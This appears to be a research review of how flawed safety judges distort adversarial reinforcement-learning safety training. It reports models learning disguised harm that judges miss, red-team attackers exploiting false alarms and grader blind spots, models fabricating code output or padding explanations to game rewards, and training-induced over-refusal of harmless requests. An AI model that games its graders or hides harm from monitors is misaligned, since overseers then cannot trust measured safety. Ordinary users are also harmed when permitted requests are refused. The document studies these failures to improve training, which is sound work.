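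Their experiment with real language models had worse results. A small model solved mathematics problems, a judge checked the answers, and a stronger model replaced the ones the judge rejected. The small model was then trained on those corrections. Throughout the run, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong according to the judge, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% because training had made the small model worse. This was a single run on mathematics, but the gap is far too large to be noise, and it did not show in the measured rate.

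### Attacker and target gain from opposite mistakes

Suppose one judge rewards both models, and the attacker earns 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, while the target earns the reverse. The attacker's expected reward is then the flag rate in the worked example, and the target's is one minus that rate.

| Output | Attacker's expected reward | Target's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
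| Disguised harm | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An attacker in this position has almost no reason to look for disguised harm, and the target earns nearly as much for it as for a harmless answer. Several published systems have incentives like these. The target in *ShallowDefend* (2026) earns a reward of 1 whenever the judge's verdict is "safe", so it gets the full reward when the judge misses a harm. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one judge's score, on a scale of 1 to 5, to set complementary rewards for the attacker and the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues do the same with a score between 0 and 1.

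GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group, so whether training reinforces disguised harm depends on the target's other answers. If the others are refusals, a disguised harm gets a slightly below-average reward, and training discourages it a little. But if an attack is strong enough to make every answer in the group harmful, disguised harm gets a much higher reward than plain harm, and training pushes the target toward it. Some plain harm may then turn into disguised harm instead of disappearing. If that happened to one in five of the 760 plain harms that training removes in the middle column, 372 harms would remain, and the true rate would be 3.7% while the measured rate would be 2.6%.

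Developers already guard against some of these escapes, though they can only write rules for the ones they anticipate. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the target's reward to zero when more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because the target might otherwise evade the judge by changing language.

False alarms reward the attacker for drawing out harmless answers. In the worked example, they are spread evenly across 2% of harmless answers, which gives the attacker little to aim for. Real false alarms can cluster as much as missed harms do. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers that stay on the topic of a harmful request but are useless in practice, such as a malware recipe that starts with tapping the Ctrl key three times. Four standard judges flagged between 84% and 95% of them. People rated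 their usability at 1.5 out of 4, against 3.4 for genuinely harmful answers. These count as false alarms only if "harmful" means usable. If it covers any attempt to comply, the judges were mostly right. But a developer who wants attacks that draw out usable instructions would be rewarding an attacker almost as much for useless answers as for usable ones.

The attacker's reward need not be the exact opposite of the target's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that using exact opposites makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can succeed by making the target produce gibberish. On harmful requests, the paper's method instead rewards the attacker when the target complies, and the target when it deflects by offering safe information on a related subject. It also rejects attacks that change the meaning of the original request.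 These changes remove the reward for eliciting gibberish, but the attacker still gets no reward for eliciting harm that the judge fails to recognize as compliance.

These incentives affect which grader errors a developer sees. An attacker rewarded for false alarms will produce more of them, and they will appear among the flagged outputs, which people are most likely to read. Because the attacker gets no reward for harm the grader misses, it will write fewer prompts that elicit such harm, and any it does elicit will stay among the unflagged outputs, which nobody reads.

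### What happened in real safety training

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the worked example. They used GRPO to train two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a fixed pool of prompts, with no attacker in the loop. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the chat model's reward was one minus that probability. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the training outputs for measurement only.

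In the middle column of the worked example, missed harm rises from 22% to 75% of all harm while falling from 2.2% to 1.6% of all outputs. The Jev runs mostly moved in the same directions, though less sharply. The researchers tracked harm that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence, comparing the first 50 training steps with the second half of training. By Qwen3Guard's labels, this harm became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and in nine of them it made up a larger share of the remaining harm. In the main run on Llama, it fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of answers and rose from 14% to 18% of harm.

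With WildGuard as the judge, the shift was as large as in the invented numbers. In one run, the share of harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 3% to 55%. The amount stayed flat at well under 1% of answers by Qwen3Guard's labels, but doubled from about 1% to 2% by gpt-oss's labels. Most of the outputs behind that increase open with a refusal and then supply what the prompt asked for, and Qwen3Guard rarely labeled them unsafe. A second run showed a smaller rise that could be chance.

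Training no longer removed harm in proportion to flags when Lee and colleagues replaced Jev's probability with a plain 1 or 0. Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed grew from 2.4% to 3.9% of all answers in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell, from 29% to about 16%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have been satisfied with this reward. This is the most worrying of their results because plain 1-or-0 rewards are common, though they tested it on only one model.

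Human labels make all of these amounts less certain. Two people labeled 200 outputs from the end of two Jev runs. Only 13% of the outputs that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful according to their final labels, and the labelers often disagreed. Lee and colleagues estimate that the measuring judges overstated confident misses seven- to ninefold. The audit covered only the last 50 steps, so it can't show whether the true amount rose or fell, and it didn't include the WildGuard runs or the runs with 1-or-0 rewards. The experiments are good evidence that the mix of remaining harm can shift toward what the judge misses, but weaker evidence of how much harm it misses.

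### One missed harm and one false alarm, job by job

Suppose an attack draws out a disguised harm and the judge marks the response safe. The attack stays out of the training set, the attacker gets no reward for it, the target gets a reward, and the final test counts a successful defense. A different judge at any of these points might catch the harm if it doesn't make the same mistake. Such attacks can be left out of the training set in every round. *ReSI* (2026) repeatedly collects attacks on the current model, using a function that marks each response as a safety violation or not, and a violation that the function misses can't guide the next round.

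A false alarm puts a failed attack into the training set, rewards the attacker for writing it, denies the target a reward it earned, and raises the measured success rate in the final test. False alarms also make up a larger share of the selected attacks as training succeeds. In the first round of the worked example, 180 of the 960 selected attacks had failed, or 19%. In the second round, 196 of the 252 selected attacks had failed, or 78%. The judge's false-alarm rate is 2% in both rounds, but the second round has much less real harm to flag. A developer who keeps training on the flagged outputs will mostly be correcting answers that were fine.

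In reinforcement learning, false alarms likewise create a signal in groups that should have none. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2% and its errors are independent, about 15% of groups of eight harmless answers contain at least one false alarm. Those are the groups that change the model, and they do so entirely because of the judge's mistakes.

### From false alarms to over-refusal

The effect of a false alarm depends on which answer the judge flags. If the judge flags a plain refusal, training discourages refusing, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. If it flags a safe but substantive answer, such as advice on recognizing a phishing email, training makes that answer less likely and favors answers the judge flags less often, which for most judges are probably refusals. When false alarms fall mainly on substantive answers, the target learns to refuse requests it could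 have answered safely. This *over-refusal* can spread to ordinary users' questions that merely resemble the attacks.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this path. In one version of training, they sent the answers Jev was unsure about to a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. In the human audit, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers of this sort, from a sample of about 30. The Llama targets trained with the second judge refused 50% and 39% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Those trained without it refused 26% and 16%, and their HarmBench results were not clearly worse. The pattern didn't hold on Qwen, where the two runs with the second judge refused 74% and 18%, and the two without it refused 48% and 77%.

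The Qwen runs without the second judge also suggest that false alarms are only part of the explanation. Both runs ended with refusal rates far above the untrained model's 18% on these prompts, although Jev had never confidently flagged a harmless answer in the researchers' earlier checks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this kind of over-refusal to pretraining, where language models learn to treat harmful-looking prompts much like harmful ones. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts then makes it refuse some harmless ones too, so even a judge that made no mistakes could produce some over-refusal. The same kind of spillover could also remove some disguised harm, as in the last column of the worked example, so a developer may not be able to get that benefit without some over-refusal.

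Most recent systems therefore include a reward that discourages refusal, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' system does. *ShallowDefend* counts an answer in a harmless conversation as safe only if it is helpful. *MAGIC* penalizes the target for refusing safe requests. It also treats answers that its judge labels "controversial" as harmful, which should reduce missed harms but increase false alarms. None of these rewards protects a safe, substantive answer to a prompt that the system has labeled harmful.

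A reward for helpfulness may also fail to cover requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness reward on harmless and general prompts, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions beat the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons, up from 23% and 34%. But Llama refused 43% and 23% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, more than in the runs without the added reward.

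## When does the attacker learn to fool the judge instead of the target?

The attacker gets the same reward when the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer as when the target gives a harmful one, so what it learns depends on which is easier to produce. Suppose one style of prompt draws out harmful answers 30% of the time, while a second draws out only harmless answers, 10% of which the judge wrongly flags. Reinforcement learning will favor the first style. The developer then trains the target until the first style works only 5% of the time. If the judge still flags 10% of the harmless answers, the second style now gets twice the average reward of the first. The attacker can therefore leave a weakness in the judge unexploited for most of a training run and start exploiting it just as the target becomes safer.

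### Rewards for attacks that did not work

OpenAI's attackers have found tricks of this sort. In some of the training tasks in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a program checks whether the target's reply breaks a rule it was given. One rule banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which would fail the check, although whoever wrote the rule probably didn't have Chinese text in mind. *GPT-Red* describes ambiguous cases like this as common tricks among its attackers but gives no count.

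Attackers can exploit language-model judges in similar ways. If a judge checks only whether an answer is harmful, the attacker can get a reward by eliciting a harmful answer to a different request. If a judge flags answers based on their topic, like the moderation tool that flagged refusals to discuss bombs, the attacker only has to raise the topic. The attacker can also rewrite a request until it is no longer harmful. The target then answers helpfully, and a judge that treats refusal as the only correct response may score the answer as compliance.

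Software failures can also look like successful attacks. Some filters *fail open*, letting everything through when they break down. The log then records the attack as unblocked, although no filter was working.

Sometimes the harmful content comes from the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in multi-turn training often answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt for the target, so the researchers set the attacker's prompt score to zero when its message contained signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate it or change its form. In these cases the judge may be right that the reply is harmful, but the target added nothing the attacker didn't already have.

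OpenAI's system gives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the task, and uses both programs and language models to detect such attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that these checks were highly effective in a qualitative review, but they give no error rate. The checks are also judges, so an attacker can earn undeserved rewards when they miss a violation.

It isn't clear how often attackers learn to fool the judge. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant examples when they trained one attacker on many different goals with a language model as the judge. In their earlier experiments, they trained an attacker on a single goal with a garak detector as the reward, and it wrote simpler attacks and hacked its reward more often. The setups differ in both the judge and the variety of goals, so either could explain the improvement. An attack can also benefit from false alarms without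 any training, as Best-of-N did in *A Coin Flip for Safety* by trying many times.

### A bank's check of its own rewards

The most detailed study of undeserved rewards for attackers is *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attacker against *guardrails*, the filters that screen requests to a financial-services model and its replies. Manual checks of early tests had shown that the rewards could overstate the number of real breaches.

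In each round of the bank's loop, one model sets four goals and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each. The guarded system responds, and a scorer rates its compliance with the bank's policy from 0 to 1. A score below 0.25 counts as a break. The attacker's reward is one minus the score. The loop then removes near-duplicate attacks and, much as GRPO does, compares each reward with the others for the same goal. It then updates the attacker once. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds, and the target was not trained.

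Several rules keep the attacker from earning rewards from software failures. If the target returns nothing, or the program cannot read the scorer's output, the attack gets a compliance score of 1, which earns no reward. The trainer then drops that attack, because even a placeholder score would shift the average it compares the other attacks to.

The loop also adds 0.1 to the spread of the rewards before dividing by it. In the earlier example of four answers with rewards of 0.02, 0, 0 and 0, this would cut the top answer's advantage from about 1.7 to 0.14, so tiny differences in score have little effect on training. The added 0.1 gives little protection against a confident mistake, because rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would still produce an advantage of 1.4.

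#### Did the attack contain what it was supposed to hide?

In one task, the attacker must place a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text so that a detector fails to notice it. The attacker can easily cheat by leaving the number out or changing a digit. Without a further check, it would get credit for evading the detector even though the detector missed nothing. The bank's loop already withholds the reward unless a direct match finds the given number in the text. But a direct match can also reject a valid attack that disguises the number with unusual characters, so the researchers compared more flexible checkers.

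| Checker, on 800 cases from the attacker's own prompts | Accepts an attack without the value | Rejects an attack with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Older language-model checker | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Text recognition plus matching | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used to reward their target models, led Opus by a handful of cases. Both were much better than the alternatives, and the three current checkers ranked in the same order by overall accuracy on 1,200 cases adapted from a public benchmark. Wrongly accepting an attack that lacks the value rewards cheating, while wrongly rejecting one that has it discourages the disguises the developer wants to find.

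#### Did the attack break the policy it was aimed at?

The bank's other check concerns *off-target* breaks, where the judge credits the attacker with breaking one policy although the reply did something else. For example, a reply might leak a customer's details when the goal was to obtain forbidden investment advice. Opus 4.8 had scored the recorded attacks, and the researchers searched its written explanations for signs of this mistake. They found 274 suspicious cases, and one author reviewed them and concluded that the attack had missed its goal in every one.

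When Liu, Kemik and colleagues gave these cases to Jev, it rejected 223 of them, or 81%. The cases were all false wins, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Jev is a strict judge, and at the same cutoff it also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus had recorded in a separate comparison. The gap between the two rates suggests that Jev can often recognize an off-target break, but some of its success comes from strictness.

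The researchers also trained a small model called Laya to reproduce Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. A perfect copy of Opus would repeat the 274 false wins, so higher agreement doesn't make Laya a more accurate judge than Opus. The researchers did not report how Laya handled those cases. Laya's 92% also isn't comparable with Jev's 80%, because Opus had recorded breaks in about 21% of the turns in Laya's test and 57% of those in Jev's (calculated from the published precision, recall and agreement). A judge that never found a break would agree with Opus about 79% of the time on Laya's test.

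All of these comparisons used recorded attacks. Liu, Kemik and colleagues did not replace the judge during training, and they say their results can't show how doing so would affect the attacker. They also note that a judge's mistake is not by itself evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it. The 274 cases come from a search for suspicious explanations, so they don't give the share of false wins among all attacks. Counting false wins in early and late rounds would be a better test of whether the attacker had learned to seek them.

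False wins can also affect which goals the bank selects. The goal generator makes vaguer goals available as the attacker accumulates wins, so a false win makes them available sooner. Vaguer goals probably make it harder for the judge to tell whether an attack hit its intended policy. The researchers note that a goal that earned an off-target reward may come up again, and they haven't tested a way to prevent this.

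### What happened when only one side trained

Liu, Jiang and colleagues used WildGuard to train one model as both attacker and target, a method they call Self-RedTeam. To measure the benefit of training both roles, they also trained an attacker against a frozen target and a target on a fixed set of prompts.

The paper's attacker must rewrite a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent. It kept a high success rate against the frozen target, but its rewrites became much less faithful to the original requests. The paper gives the drop as "∼60%" without making clear whether faithfulness fell to 60% or by 60%.

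The reward formula may explain the drift. The attacker earns a bonus if WildGuard gives the rewrite the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original request. If the attacker turns a harmless request into a harmful one, it loses that bonus but may gain two other rewards, one if the target gives a harmful answer and one if the target doesn't refuse. Half of the original requests were harmless, so an attacker that made every request harmful would still earn the label bonus on the other half. The paper doesn't report which way the labels changed, so this explanation is a guess.

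The bonus also compares only labels, not subjects, so an attacker that replaces one harmful topic with another keeps the whole bonus. This may be why the attacker-only run repeatedly turned unrelated starting points into requests about disinformation campaigns. WildGuard could have judged every resulting answer correctly, but the rewards were still undeserved because the attacker had stopped attacking the requests it was given.

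The attacker's methods narrowed too. GPT-4o sorted 248 of the late attacks into 35 known tactics, and 214 of those attacks (86%) wrapped the request in a detailed context or story. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

In the target-only run, by contrast, the target soon scored almost perfectly on its training prompts but did less well on unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts from two test sets that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-14B.

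| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN ("Do Anything Now" jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74% | 22% |
| Target only | 51% | 12% |
| Self-play | 27% | 4% |

Training only the target still helped, and its disadvantage was sometimes smaller. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues added ordinary conversation training to both methods, the WildJailbreak rates were 51% and 37%. With the same addition on Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 26% and 21%, and the target-only version did slightly better on DAN and on HarmBench's adversarial prompts. The fixed training prompts appear to have been plain requests without jailbreaks. A near-perfect score on those prompts is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, even if the judge grades every answer correctly.

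Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing at a much larger scale. Attackers trained alone mainly beat the target they had trained against, did worse against other targets, and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. The researchers mention this result but don't publish the numbers.

### Attackers that abandon the task without any reward for it

An attacker can also drift when nobody is training it. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on single-turn attacks and then used it in long conversations. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, after about 15 turns the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's polite, cooperative tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights.

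The attacker never saw the judges' scores, so its drift wasn't reward hacking. Owiredu-Ashley attributes the drift to the difference between training and use. The attacker had learned from short, hostile examples, but a long conversation fills up with the target's courteous replies. That explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it or give the number of preliminary runs. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to 10 turns and told the attacker not to mirror the target's tone. Because both changes came at once, the results can't show which of them helped.

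Drift makes the target look safer than it is, even when the judge makes no mistakes. A friendly message gets a harmless reply, the judge correctly labels it harmless, and the developer counts another successful defense. In the 11 ADVERSA conversations in which the attacks failed, the targets' replies moved toward refusal in later turns. ADVERSA interprets this as a sign that the targets recognized persistent attackers, but a weakening attacker could produce some of the same pattern. The experiment had only 15 conversations, one for each combination of target and goal, which is too few to settle the question.

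Attackers may also refuse to attack. In ADVERSA's early tests, GPT-4 turned down about 85% of requests to write attacks. The fine-tuned attacker refused only three times in the main experiment, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as 3 of 10 possible turns, but the round-by-round scores in a shorter version of *ADVERSA* by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues imply 3 of 41. Refusals at that rate would have had little effect on Gemini's result. Refusals can be much more common when attacker and target share a model. In self-play with Llama-3.1-8B, about a quarter of the attacker's sampled outputs were refusals, compared with almost none for the Qwen models.

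### What the target trains on afterwards

Refusals, friendly messages and off-topic attacks are mostly wasted as training examples, because the target answers them safely without learning to resist anything. The main harm is wasted computing time, but they also raise the target's average reward, making it look better at handling real attacks than it is.

A harmful request that the attacker has rewritten into a harmless one can do more damage if the system still labels it harmful. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' loop, the judge scores the reply against the original harmful objective, so a detailed, on-topic reply can apparently earn the attacker some reward even if it isn't harmful. The target would then lose reward for a useful answer to a harmless question, and could learn to refuse such questions. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' loop, WildGuard labels the rewritten request instead, which avoids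 the problem if the label is right.

Paulus and colleagues use a judge that compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one by one. Their system rejects rewrites that change the meaning of the original request. For a rejected rewrite, it chooses at random which of the target's two answers to prefer, so the example doesn't consistently push the target in either direction. This wastes the example but prevents a mislabeled request from teaching the target to refuse. It works only if the judge detects the change in meaning.

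When the attacker relies mostly on one tactic, the target gets little training against the others. If 86% of 10,000 attacks use one tactic, all other tactics together get only 1,400 examples. The attack success rate may then fall because the target has learned to resist that one tactic, and a final test with the same attacker would miss the lack of training against the others. If the favored tactic also depends on the judge's false alarms, most of the supposed attacks are not real attacks.

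Better judges alone won't necessarily restore variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tended to make their attacker repetitive, and two recent techniques meant to counter this did not solve it. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from their best trained attackers. The bank's loop removes near-duplicate wording, but the bank's researchers acknowledge that one successful tactic can still dominate.

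Changing the targets seems to help more. Wallace and colleagues often saw their attacker settle on a narrow set of strategies when it played against a single target. They then trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

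## Why are consistent errors worse than random ones?

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of a target's harmful answers. The first misses them at random, while the second misses only those written as stories, which make up 20% of the total. An audit would find the same miss rate for both. But the target can't get more harmful answers past the first judge by changing its writing style, whereas it can get the full reward from the second every time if it learns to answer in stories.

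The second judge has a *blind spot*, a recognizable kind of output that it consistently misjudges. A blind spot is *exploitable* if the model in training produces that kind of output often enough for the reward to reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and concluded that exploitability matters more than how often a judge errs.

Most of the studies trained models on mathematics, and none did safety training. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

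### What random errors do to the average reward

Suppose a good answer should earn 1 and a bad answer 0. The judge wrongly rewards a bad answer with probability $a$ and wrongly withholds the reward from a good one with probability $b$. Bad answers then earn $a$ on average and good answers earn $1-b$. The difference is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Reinforcement learning compares answers with each other, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. The training signal is the difference between how often the judge rewards good answers and how often it rewards bad ones. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. If $J$ is negative, bad answers get higher rewards on average than good ones.

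$J$ is the same whether the attacker or the target is being trained, because both error rates lower it in either case. The error rates in the earlier audits give a $J$ of 0.74 for Timm and colleagues' judge and about 0.55 for the HarmBench classifier on GCG outputs. Both judges would provide a usable training signal if their errors were random.

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which the errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between good and bad answers then becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the share of answers that the judge rewards.

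The division matters most when one kind of answer is rare. If a target gives harmful answers to 10% of attacks and groups are large, the gap is 3.3 with a perfect judge. It falls to 2.7 if the judge randomly misses 30% of harmful answers, and to 1.4 if the judge catches all of them but randomly flags 30% of harmless ones, although $J$ is 0.7 in both cases. False alarms shrink the gap more here because there are nine times as many harmless answers to misjudge. The attacker's rewards mirror the target's, so its gaps are the same size.

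### What theory predicts, and a test in code

Let $p$ be the share of bad answers a model gives to a prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' theory, $p$ changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes systematically. If $J$ is below zero, bad answers take over.

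One experiment tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the test programs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | Bad answers rewarded | Good answers denied reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
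| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model's performance collapsed as soon as $J$ dropped below zero. But the runs were too short to show that training with random errors eventually catches up. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested for this on school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap persisted when they used more compute to sample more answers per prompt. A longer run might still close the gap, because sampling more answers per prompt is different from training for more steps. Either way, a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model.

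### Where the formula stops working

Many training systems penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Random errors weaken the reward signal but not this penalty, so training settles at a lower success rate, however long it runs. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a penalty, random errors slow learning and also lower the final success rate, though the model still ends up better than it started.

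$J$ also doesn't measure how errors are distributed within a group of answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested the effect of this on Python problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reversing every verdict in 10% of the groups lowered the best validation score only from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing the same share of individual verdicts lowered it to 0.864. Reversing a whole group reverses every comparison in it, but the correctly graded groups outweigh it on average. Errors on individual answers scramble the ranking within a group. The 0.864 score comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

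The claim in the paper's title is based mainly on the results for whole-group errors. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the score from clean training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals include larger losses. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they note that such errors do not model persistent blind spots.

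Some results contradict the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4. In another study, purely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21 points, nearly as much as the 29 points from correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The benchmark may have been in the model's pretraining data, or GRPO's limit on update size may have amplified useful behaviors the model already had.

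But the assumption that matters most for safety is that a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is good or bad. The worked example violates this assumption, because $J$ was 0.93 for plain harm and only 0.08 for disguised harm. The overall $J$ therefore fell from 0.76 to 0.23 as training removed the plain harm.

### When errors follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with an exact judge and added one flaw at a time. Some flaws were random, while others depended on something in the answer, such as a particular word. The table gives each model's accuracy after training.

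| Flaw in the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
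| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models scored 20.6% and 16.2% before training, so rewarding "python" left them far worse than no training would have. Most of the random errors lowered scores by a few points. OLMo lost 13 points, a substantial drop but far from a collapse, when the judge rejected half of its right answers.

"Certainly" and "python" earned the same undeserved reward but had different effects because the models used the words differently. A model could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution and get the full reward whether or not the answer was right, so it stopped improving. With "python", the models learned to write code and then make up its output, since they couldn't run it.

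Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average amount by which an exact judge would score answers containing the trigger above or below the rest of their group. They did 51 more training runs of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that tended to appear in better answers usually produced a plateau. With "to the result", for example, accuracy settled at 68%. Phrases that tended to appear in worse answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" appeared in about 13% of the untrained model's answers, and after training with it, the model repeated its instructions and got 2% right. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but only 6% of the untrained model's answers contained it. The phrase disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

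A flaw's effect therefore depends on the model as well as the judge. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not harm it. A judge with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse model. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the judge wrongly rewarded fewer answers at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them toward consistently high or low answers.

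The trigger also has to produce the undeserved reward reliably. When "python" did so only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the trigger at all, presumably because correct answers soon earned more reward.

Consistently withheld rewards did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the judge rejected every answer in English. Qwen and OLMo still learned to do the sums, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

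The researchers also tested how often training would need a trusted, exact judge. Using it on one training step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. For "python", that only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the exact judge on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct answers, so the flawed judge approved everything and the exact judge supplied nearly all the useful signal.

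### Undeserved rewards that did little harm

Consistent errors don't always cause damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the test programs in MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. Developers use these tests as a judge, but each problem has about three, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project added about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained small models on either the original tests or the added ones, with five runs of 400 steps for each.

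The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs earned a reward although they failed the added tests, and an audit found that nearly half of them were wrong. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the added tests, and according to Zhang's analysis, a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training, and the model produced the same wrong outputs before training. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

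MBPP's errors are consistent, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. But a wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually fails the next problem's, whereas "python" worked on every arithmetic problem.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated the effect of consistent errors by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. Their judge accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% when each problem had its own.

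The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each time the grader accepts a given wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and each rejection makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. Results for the shared answer varied widely around the average, with the ten runs ending anywhere between 2% and 56%. Whether wrong answers became more or less common than at the start also depended on the learning rate. But wherever training converged, widely shared errors ended up more common than isolated ones.

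A safety judge could make both kinds of error. If it misreads one technical term, an attacker may be able to exploit the mistake in only a few requests, like a wrong program that passes one problem's tests. If it passes harmful content written as a story, the attacker could use the same style for thousands of requests.

### Seven flawed judges and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven flawed judges with an exact one. In the experiment, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model's task is to explain each decision by naming the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation scores well if it names those features and no others.

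The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each judge. Its true quality started at 0.731 and averaged 0.871 after training with the exact judge. One flawed judge checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when three were enough. The measured reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

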